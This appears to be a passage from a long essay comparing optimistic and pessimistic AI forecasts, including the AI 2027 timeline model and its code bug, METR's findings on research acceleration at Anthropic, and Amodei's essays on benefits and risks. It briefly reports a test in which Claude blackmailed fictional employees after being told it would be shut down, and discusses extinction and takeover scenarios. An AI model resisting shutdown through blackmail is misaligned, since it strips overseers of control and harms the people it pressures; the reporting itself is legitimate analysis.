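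They conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science, because it describes nonexistent, ultrapowerful beings and offers a choice between salvation and extinction.

### Their own forecasts

A few weeks earlier, the same three founders had published two optimist essays. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that machines will eventually do virtually all human jobs, and say that bans can only delay this. No observation could refute that prediction by a given date, because it could still come true later. They also offer a rule that is easier to test: efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick, overwhelming advantages. A worldwide ban on AI that held for fifty years would be evidence against this rule, but they don't say how long a delay must last to count as prevention. They accept that human cloning looks like a genuine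 counterexample, then set it aside because its benefits would be slow to arrive and only one generation has passed.

The other forecast is about wealth. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call a tenfold increase in GDP "a very conservative estimate" of what full automation could bring, and they expect most people to live far better than today's prosperous do. A fully automated economy would refute this if output only tripled, or if output soared but most people were poorer. Again, they give no date. The test would also come only after wages had collapsed, which the founders themselves expect to happen. By then, anyone who had wrongly trusted the forecast could not go back to living on a salary. The founders make the same complaint about the book, that its decisive evidence arrives only after the decision.

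They do give reasons from history. Mechanisation made child labour unnecessary, and governments in rich countries have raised social spending from less than 10 percent of GDP to between 15 and 35 percent over about a century. Their comparison with Qatar is shakier. Qatari citizens live very well on the work of migrants, who make up about 94 percent of the workforce, and Barnett and colleagues expect humanity to live like that on the work of machines. This assumes that the machines will stay obedient, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

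The founders have given dates elsewhere. Ege Erdil told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker can do in around 2045. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. In the earlier discussion *AI Timelines*, his median for automating 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 40 years, against 13 for the researcher Ajeya Cotra and 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo. So Erdil commits to figures and changes them. But a median gives only even odds that the event will happen by that date, so a miss would be mild evidence against him. More importantly, these dates are for when machines will be able to do the work, not for when the promised prosperity should appear.

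One dispute between the optimists is easier to settle. Andreessen expects rising wages even if machines replace every existing job, because new industries will hire people. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below what a person needs to survive. Statisticians already measure wages, so comparing the two predictions gives a better test of each theory than either offers alone.

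Luke Drago criticized the Mechanize founders' reasoning too. In *Technocalvinism*, he rejected their determinism and argued that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others. Drago, who also runs a start-up, brought in motives as well, opening with an epigraph about people who lack courage and find a philosophy to excuse it. He likened the founders to Calvinists within a few weeks of their likening Yudkowsky and Soares to theologians.

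### The burning room

Defenders of risk writing have a reply that would apply to all these critics. In a forum argument over whether pessimists reason badly, one defender gave the example of a dog sitting in a burning room. Some people predict that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and the dog will die. If their opponents say the fire will soon go out, events can test the two predictions within minutes. If their opponents agree that the fire will grow but insist the dog will be fine, and both sides expect the same events until the end, their theories are equally untestable until then.

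Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the same argument directly to Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize. Kokotajlo thinks that calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it and some rival make the same predictions. By his account, pessimists predicted that human-level AI was coming and that it would kill everyone, and nearly everyone else denied both. When the first prediction began to look right, the others accepted it and called the second unfalsifiable.

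Suppose someone gives extinction a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies those odds by the probability of the evidence if the pessimists are right, divided by its probability if they are wrong. If both sides considered the evidence equally likely, this ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. If the pessimists' theory made the evidence twice as likely, the odds become 1 to 2, or about 33 percent. So a critic can't conclude that the theory is false just because it makes no distinctive predictions. The critic has to argue about how plausible the theory was before the evidence came in.

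Another participant objected that this isn't the usual meaning of the word. Jesus's return would refute the prediction that he will never return, but no amount of waiting can refute the prediction that he will. By the usual definition, undated forecasts of doom and of full automation are likewise harder to refute than their denials. The definition has limited practical use for doom, though, because nobody would be left to record that the optimists were wrong.

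Betting is one way to expose a disagreement before then. A sceptic who commented on the Mechanize essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon. A believer replied that winning the bet would be worthless, because by then everybody would be dead or have all the money they wanted. The believer suggested taking $1,000 immediately and paying back $2,000 in 2035, adjusted for investment returns. The sceptic had first read the $2,000 as a flat sum, and calculated that shares growing at 7.5 percent a year would multiply the stake by 1.92 in nine years. With a one-in-four chance that the believer wouldn't pay, the sceptic would need 2.56 times the stake to break even. They continued to negotiate the terms.

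### What a confident theory owes

Barnett was discussing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He understood several people there to put the chance of doom above 80 percent unless the world pauses AI development, while his own figure was below 20 percent. He answered that anyone whose model of AI supports such a sweeping and confident conclusion should be able to use it to predict something new about the years before the catastrophe.

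Others in these threads gave examples of forecasts with and without intermediate predictions. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before it does, and scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast it for 2040 and 2070. But endings are sometimes easier to predict than what comes before. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it is almost certain to decay within an hour. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves either, but people know it will beat a human. Barnett accepted that such cases exist and asked for the AI equivalent of the physics behind radioactive decay. People know how atoms decay and how chess programs perform because they have observed both many times. He had seen no comparable reason to expect AI development to lead to one particular ending however it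 unfolds, and he didn't think it was obvious that humans and AIs would be playing a game only one side could win.

Whether an early prediction is distinctive also matters. A commenter on the Mechanize essay argued that Yudkowsky doesn't deserve credit for foreseeing how today's models misbehave, because researchers had noticed AI exploiting badly designed rewards long before. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a reward for moving toward its goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. Another critic noted that some early claims particular to MIRI look wrong, such as the expectation that clever algorithms would matter more than computing power. Kokotajlo replied that algorithms have produced about half of the progress. If the critic is right, MIRI's theory made testable claims, some of which failed, so it isn't unfalsifiable.

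Kokotajlo is right that a lack of early tests doesn't make doom unlikely, but Barnett is also right that it should keep people from being nearly certain of doom. Someone who starts with a 20 percent chance of doom and then sees only what both sides expected has no grounds for raising it to 95 percent. Barnett also applied his standard to individuals, telling Kokotajlo that he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views "unfalsifiable" because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

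The same reasoning applies when Barnett and his co-founders call full automation "inevitable," a stronger claim than 80 percent. They come closest to an early prediction when they say that any country that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. That claim is distinctive and observable, and would be a good test if they said how quickly.

### The forum critic and the burden of proof

In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, fergusq looks for faults that would leave a claim unsupported even if it were falsifiable. One is using a story as evidence, which the post says both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* do. In one of the book's parables, a king threatens to kill any alchemist who fails to make gold, along with the alchemist's whole village, and alchemists try anyway. To fergusq, the gold seemed to stand for godlike AI, which fergusq considers impossible, and the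 king's threat for the bankruptcy awaiting OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for making AI safe, and the king for AI killing everyone. A story can illustrate a conclusion, but it can't establish one if readers can draw opposite lessons from it.

Another fault fergusq identifies is building a model to get a desired result. In fergusq's city, supporters of a railway project produce an optimistic forecast and opponents a pessimistic one by adjusting how many drivers will switch to trains. Ordinary citizens can't find the errors, so fergusq advises them to be very sceptical of any model that experts haven't broadly accepted. The models behind *AI 2027* are the post's main example.

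The remaining fault is using evidence for one thing as evidence for another. The example is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. In fergusq's summary, Aschenbrenner argues that because AI performs like a smart high-school student on some tasks, it will reach PhD level on all of them once developers remove the limits that hold it back. In the same post, fergusq similarly objects to treating progress on coding tests, where a computer can check the answers, as evidence of progress elsewhere. The criticism is of the inference, so Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, and unlike a parable, it can be checked against events.

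The longest argument in the comments was about who bears the burden of proof. In it, fergusq argued that extinction from AI is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. An opponent replied that leaving things as they are is also a decision with consequences, and that a government without good studies still has to choose. Courts formally assign the burden of proof to one side, but the opponent thought policymakers should just make the best decision they can with the information they have.

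In reply, fergusq said that donors could spend the money on something with a proven benefit instead of on AI. The opponent answered with an example of two shares, one very likely to return between 1 and 2 percent and the other between 0 and 10 percent. The second is less certain, but most people would expect it to earn more.

A third commenter gave the strongest argument for caution. People who compare many causes and choose the one with the highest estimate will tend to choose one whose estimate is too high, so they should reduce uncertain estimates before comparing them. The commenter suggested that if one cause is ten times less certain than another, its estimate should shrink by a factor of 100. The standard formula gives something close to this, because the reduction depends on the square of the error. Suppose the true benefits of different causes typically vary by 1 unit around zero.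 An estimate with a typical error of 1 keeps half its value, and one with a typical error of 10 keeps about 1 percent. The second shrinks about 50 times as much as the first, and this ratio approaches 100 if both estimates are very noisy. The opponent accepted the adjustment but pointed out that a large enough benefit could remain large after it.

That seems the right way to settle it. Weak evidence should count for less, sometimes for very little, but calling it unscientific doesn't reduce its weight to zero. But fergusq is right that we need some threshold in practice, since creationists can also offer "limited evidence" and point to enormous stakes.

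Another difficulty with the argument from the status quo is that "status quo" is ambiguous. If it means present law, people who want to stop AI are asking for a change and should justify it. If it means the world as people now know it, the founders of Mechanize want the larger change, because they hope to end paid work as soon as possible.

fergusq names no optimist essay as a target, unless *Situational Awareness* counts as one for expecting such rapid progress. But the same standards would apply to optimists unchanged. Andreessen cites thousands of studies in which more intelligent people do better in life, and infers that AI will improve nearly everything. Those studies compare people with other people, so they are the kind of mismatched evidence the post describes. In the railway example, fergusq mocks politicians who promise a brighter future as well as their pessimistic opponents. And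 someone who thinks godlike AI is impossible is unlikely to be lenient toward essays that promise its benefits.

The post applies a looser standard to its own claims. A commenter noticed that fergusq wants academic consensus behind models but supports the attack on *AI 2027* with two blog posts. fergusq replied that academics have barely discussed *AI 2027*, which explains the lack of better sources but doesn't provide any. The post also links to an earlier argument that AI risk is neither important, neglected nor tractable. When the opponent asked whether fergusq thought AI wouldn't be a big deal in the near future, fergusq answered that regulating realistic threats such as deepfakes is worthwhile but saves few lives. That is a reason to spend the money elsewhere, but it doesn't support the claim that the larger danger is unimportant with the rigorous studies fergusq asks of people who believe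 in that danger.

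## How three forecasts were checked: AI 2027, AI as Normal Technology and The Gentle Singularity

Cowen took his evidence against *AI 2027* from titotal, a computational physicist who had gone through the scenario's code. Two much calmer forecasts appeared within about ten weeks of *AI 2027*'s publication in April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can manage its dangers. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects abundance in the 2030s. Readers can rerun the code behind *AI 2027* and compare Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples with the record, but Altman gives them very little to check.

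### How the timeline model worked

Scott Alexander summarised the plot of AI 2027 in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In one of the two endings, AI then kills everyone.

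AI 2027 offers several models to support this story. The one titotal examined estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder," an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic did the main forecasting for that model.

The simpler of their two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gave AIs tasks and recorded how long people needed for the same work. An AI has an "80 percent time horizon" of one hour if it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed it would take 4.5 months to double. Jurkovic set the horizon for superhuman coding at a month and a half of work, and Lifland set it at ten years.

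The result depends heavily on whether later doublings also take 4.5 months. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings, or a little over six years at a steady pace. But Lifland and Jurkovic gave almost half the weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve, 16 doublings take about three years.

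Finally, they accounted for AI speeding up the research. As the simulated AIs improve, each month of real time produces more than a month of progress. They ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which gave a range of dates.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) first objects to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, wherever it starts. One Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

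METR's 11 data points were too few to show which curve was right. When titotal fitted two different curves to them, both fitted very well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

### An error in the speed-up

The clearest error was in how the forecast accounted for AI's help with research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that progress was already about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland's central estimate was that it would be 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. The code had to fill in the values between these two.

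It multiplied the whole figure by a constant factor at each step. Halfway through the required progress, the figure was therefore the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, or about 3.06. At that point in the simulation, each month of real time counted as roughly three months of research.

When titotal ran the calculation backwards, it gave a speed of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that researchers who used AI then made slower progress than they would have made without it. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants sped up progress in algorithms by 3 to 30 percent between 2022 and 2024. In titotal's view, an unjustified equation caused the problem.

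The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later found that the code didn't do what Lifland had intended. He had meant to apply the constant factor only to the speed above the normal level of 1, which is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end. The square root of 0.1 × 7.5 is about 0.87, and adding 1 gives a speed of 1.87 at the halfway point. Calculated this way, the speed never falls below 1, however far back someone runs the model. The bug had made simulated research at the halfway point more than 60 percent too fast. Fixing it alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

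The model has only about 300 lines of code, and the AI Futures Project says hundreds of people gave feedback on the scenario before publication. Neither they nor the authors caught this bug, and the authors had not run the model backwards to compare it with the past.

Other faults were in the presentation. The authors had posted a graph of rising time horizons on their website and on social media, and Alexander called it *AI 2027*'s prediction, but the model hadn't produced it. The second, more complicated forecasting method included a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation never used it. It used dates the forecasters chose themselves. At first titotal called the write-up false. After finding a table that listed the dates, titotal withdrew the word but still thought the write-up was misleading.

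### The authors' reply

Lifland replied within hours, for himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal, offered him $500 under the group's scheme for rewarding people who found mistakes, and said the criticisms weren't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. He later edited the comment to say that they might.

The full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, followed about six months later. The group had corrected the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, pointed out, and a few it had found itself. In the simpler method, with Lifland's estimates, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

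The group also added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. It corrected the description of the graph and dropped an argument for the superexponential curve after titotal showed that the argument, if it worked at all, supported the opposite conclusion. A note on the website now explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their median estimates were later.

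They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures horizons by how long tasks take people. If AI gets there after a finite amount of progress, the doublings must eventually speed up. As for the nanoseconds, they said that anyone who starts with a much weaker AI should also assume a longer first doubling, because the time needed depends on how capable the AI already is. That is a sensible fix. But the infinite-horizon argument shows only that the doublings must speed up eventually. It gives no reason to think they were already speeding up when the horizon was 15 minutes, and Lifland himself thought the curve too aggressive at short horizons.

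The deeper disagreement was about what to do with a weak model. People were making life decisions based on *AI 2027*, and titotal thought they should look for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that nobody can avoid guessing. Law students pay for years of school before their careers begin, so ignoring AI when deciding whether to enroll amounts to assuming that it will arrive late. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, adds that acting on short timelines may be wise because wrongly ignoring them would do so much harm.

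Commenters on titotal's post gave examples of models that did harm. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. European governments justified austerity with a paper on public debt that turned out to contain a spreadsheet error. These examples show that a bad model can be worse than none if people trust it too much. But Lifland's law student still has to decide, and could reasonably look at several models and give AI 2027's little weight.

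### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor criticised a different kind of number, the probability of extinction by AI, in their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They considered three ways to support such a probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. They can derive the figure from a tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but no such theory of AI exists. Or they can use their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not treat as a measurement.

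People who forecast elections or wars can build up a track record, but a record is little help in judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. Even if the first forecaster were right, there would have been a 37 percent chance of seeing no disasters, so the result hardly counts against the higher estimate. Bringing that chance down to 5 percent would take about 300 such forecasts with no disaster, and there are not 300 comparable cases of superhuman AI to check.

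A 2026 response on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by someone who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even though some of them are true. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, perhaps eighty years before anything like a consensus. But the author would expect vaccine bans sooner than good AI laws if governments relaxed the rules, and was therefore more sympathetic to the 2024 essay than most people with the same fears.

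The same author thinks these rules could get people killed, because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. METR ran a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When it tried to study late-2025 tools, participants dropped out or switched tasks because they didn't want to risk working without AI. The author still hopes researchers can agree on enough facts to justify technical standards in time.

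The 2024 argument also limits what Narayanan and Kapoor can claim in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect slow change because factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and because hospitals and other cautious institutions adopt new tools slowly. They are forecasting from similar past events, which they had said was impossible for extinction. They can fairly reply that new technologies have spread many times, while AI has never caused an extinction. But the comparison works only if AI is similar enough to electricity, which people who fear AI deny. And if the chance of catastrophe can't be calculated, they can't use a calculation to show that it is small.

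"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, meaning that societies should prepare to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. This policy makes sense over a wide range of probabilities of harm, so it partly avoids the need to estimate the danger. An optimist who wants governments to speed AI up because the gains will outweigh the dangers needs such an estimate to make that comparison.

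Predictions of benefit do somewhat better on the same test. Economists have records of what earlier inventions did for incomes and health, and benefits arrive gradually, so people can check a prediction along the way. The records help less with a prediction far beyond anything in them, such as a decade of scientific progress every year. A government should treat a confident figure in such a prediction much as it would treat a confident figure for doom.

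Narayanan and Kapoor have also criticised optimists. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is largely about companies selling AI products that don't work as advertised, and about exaggerated claims for the technology. It would be hard to accuse them of demanding evidence only from people who fear AI, though readers may think they underestimate it.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that AI was already spreading quickly even in cautious professions, since many doctors, for example, consult chatbots without waiting for hospital approval. *AI 2027* also doesn't depend on fast adoption everywhere, because its intelligence explosion begins inside AI companies, which can use their own models as soon as they work. That is probably the strongest objection to an argument based on how slowly the rest of the economy changes.

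Later in 2025, members of both groups wrote a joint essay on what they agreed about. They accepted that AI will behave like a normal technology until it becomes far more general and capable, and that such an AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. So they disagree mostly about when, or whether, such an AI will arrive.

### Altman's short forecast

Altman's essay is a few pages long. He wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems able to work out new insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He also said that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that people still had to solve AI alignment.

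Experts did ask how OpenAI had arrived at one figure in the essay, WIRED reported in June 2025. Altman had written that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. Their questions included what counted as an average query and whether the figure covered cooling and training. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, bluntly dismissed the figure because Altman had not explained it.

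Critics objected that Altman, an optimist, gave no derivation for his figure for energy use per query. He also gave none for his forecast of abundance in the 2030s, which matters much more. The per-query figure is easier to question because an engineer knows what to ask about a number in watt-hours. To test the abundance forecast, someone would first have to decide how much energy counts as abundant, who should have it, and by what year.

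### Does openness attract criticism?

Some of the asymmetry may reflect how much *AI 2027* disclosed. Nobody could have found the 0.6 without the code. Oscar Davies, in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, complains that the scenario cites reports that don't support its predictions, which he could check only because it gave citations. Lifland said in an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is worth working out specific ones, even if any particular one is unlikely.

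Being open about its forecasts also brought *AI 2027* bad press when those forecasts changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI as 2028 when the scenario appeared and late 2030 by January 2026. Newspapers reported a delay, under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. AI Futures Project complained that several papers had compared the old most likely year with the new median, a comparison that is impossible when a forecaster never gives a median. A long tail of late dates can make the median years later than the most likely year in the same forecast, so comparing the two can suggest a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

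Openness only partly explains why titotal wrote the critique. At first, titotal was happy to ignore the scenario and wait for it to fail, but it kept spreading, and AI 2027 presented it as the result of detailed research. titotal accepts rough models and science fiction but objects to people treating them as rigorous. By that standard, Altman's essay is less objectionable, because he doesn't claim to have done any modelling. But a critic who cares mainly about influence would have to take it just as seriously, because Altman runs one of the companies whose plans it describes.

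The explanation also fails as a general rule, because people complain about hidden evidence too. When METR reported on Anthropic in November 2026, the company had redacted much of the evidence, and one sceptic of an intelligence explosion said the report was missing too much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR had said that the evidence existed, which made the gap more obvious than it would be in an essay with no evidence behind it.

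A fair comparison would count a forecast's lack of a derivation as a fault in itself. *AI 2027* gave a bad derivation and improved it after criticism. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* gives none, so nobody can correct it in the same way.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

For most of its first year, *AI 2027* seemed too fast, and Kokotajlo said so in November 2025. The forecasters then began moving their dates earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses," partly because people disagree so strongly about the superexponential curve. By then they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

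The largest change came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks at the company, METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

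In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think an AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance at somewhat under 50 percent.

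*AI 2027* has so far done well on the pace of AI research, but this doesn't vindicate the original model. The bug made simulated research too fast, and it was right to fix it even though the fix moved the forecast dates further from what METR later found. The newer model also did badly on the pace of research. Less than three months before the November update, even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues reported this themselves and listed possible reasons, without reaching a firm conclusion.

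The evidence also counts against titotal on one point. At the end of the critique, titotal declined to offer an alternative model but was confident that a "software-only singularity," in which AI improves itself mainly through better programs, would not work. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. This makes it harder to be confident that such a feedback loop can't run away, though it doesn't prove that one will. It doesn't affect titotal's criticisms of the code.

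METR's figure has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers warned that their index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate fell to 1.4 when they included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, Mother Jones reports. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. One method in the November update still extrapolates from workers' self-reports, though Lifland and colleagues warn that these may be too optimistic.

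None of this tests the catastrophe in *AI 2027*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An AI company can be ahead of the scenario's schedule even if its models don't have the goals of the scenario's AIs.

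Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is harder to score because its main claim is about how long the rest of society takes to use what AI companies build. Faster research inside an AI company counts against anyone who expected AI to change slowly everywhere, but the company is one of the heaviest users of AI in the world, so its experience is weak evidence about hospitals or factories. A few years of very rapid growth across the whole economy would refute the forecast, and slow growth despite far more capable AI would support it.

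Altman was right about 2026. AI systems have produced many new results this year, including a proof in November of the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published no model, while AI 2027 did publish one and events did not match it. Altman also runs a company that builds these systems and could see unreleased ones, which may have helped him more than any theory. That kind of knowledge is useful for a forecast one year ahead, but much less useful for predicting who will share in the abundance he predicts for the 2030s.

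## Dario Amodei's essay on AI's benefits and his essay on its dangers

Unlike Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) how he reached his bold forecast of AI's benefits. He later wrote an equally long-winded warning about AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The two essays are the most closely matched pair of texts in this dispute.

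Both essays assume the same technology, which Amodei calls "powerful AI." He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory experiments. It can work alone for weeks, and millions of copies can run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter."

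### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's central estimate is that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years. He begins with the limits on such a system. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Particle physicists lack data, which greater intelligence alone wouldn't provide. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and habits change slowly, and no system can break the laws of physics.

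He then argues that progress in biology depends on a small number of discoveries. New tools and techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, better microscopes and mRNA vaccines, arrive about once a year and by his estimate drive more than half of all progress. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects are often small ones that nobody expected much from. And many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue them at the same time.

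Making discoveries at ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years would yield 50 to 100 years' worth. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because cells would still need time to grow and some experiments would depend on the results of others. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since many projects could run at once. His estimate is therefore very loose, as the highest figure he would consider is 10 to 20 times his central one.

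The tenfold increase is the weakest step. Amodei gives reasons to think that more talent would help, but they would support a threefold increase just as well. The increase also applies only to the discoveries behind "more than half" of progress. If those became ten times as frequent and the other half of progress stayed at its old pace, biology would move 5.5 times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take about 9 to 18 years. Amodei avoids this by saying that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. His claim is plausible for research, but less so for getting treatments to patients.

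New drugs would also have to get through clinical trials faster. Amodei attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines in nine months, and he thinks his forecast would still hold with a delay of about a year per drug.

Amodei lists what might follow, including a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer deaths and cases, and says the list is "not based on any rigorous methodology." Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, so he says people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that rate, the death rate would fall by about 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in a century. A 95 percent fall would take about 148 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of the old trend into less time.

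### Giving an amateur an expert's skill

Biological weapons are the danger in the second essay that compares most directly with the first essay's benefits, because they involve the same science. Amodei argues that killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, which rarely coincide. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who may want to kill many people can't make the weapon. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, had also tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola.

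Powerful AI could give a loner an expert's ability by coaching them through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support staff help someone fix a computer. Amodei reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company then added filters that block dangerous answers. He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

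Amodei answers several objections and says the best is that people who could do this may never try. An attack would take patience that most disturbed people lack, and the attackers might catch the disease themselves and couldn't easily choose their victims. He replies that motives change and that an attack only has to happen once. He thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as the means become widely available, but he sees a serious risk of one over a few years, with millions of people able to try.

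How serious the risk is depends on how likely each person with the means is to carry out an attack, and Amodei doesn't give that number. Suppose ten million people had the means. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63 percent a year. If each person's chance were one in a billion, it would be about 1 percent. Nobody has the data to choose between those figures. Anthropic's measurements don't settle the matter either, because a tiny chance may still be tiny after it triples.

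### Evidence, hedges and tests

The first essay has 29 footnotes and the second has 46, though many in both are asides. The more important difference is the kind of evidence. Amodei supports his forecast about biology with the history of past discoveries and his own experience as a biologist. For the dangers, he can also cite tests of existing AI systems, such as an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees after being told it would be shut down. But many of those tests are Anthropic's own, so readers have to trust the company or look for other teams' results. Both essays had some informal review, though the reviewers could not have stopped Amodei from publishing. He thanks the people who read drafts, and four of them, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, read both.

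Amodei hedges heavily in both essays. He describes the benefits essay as guesses that could easily be wrong, and hopes that a group of experts will write a better version. In the essay on dangers, he says that nothing is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," yet he soon gives powerful AI "a very strong chance" of arriving within a few years. He doesn't put a probability on catastrophe in either essay.

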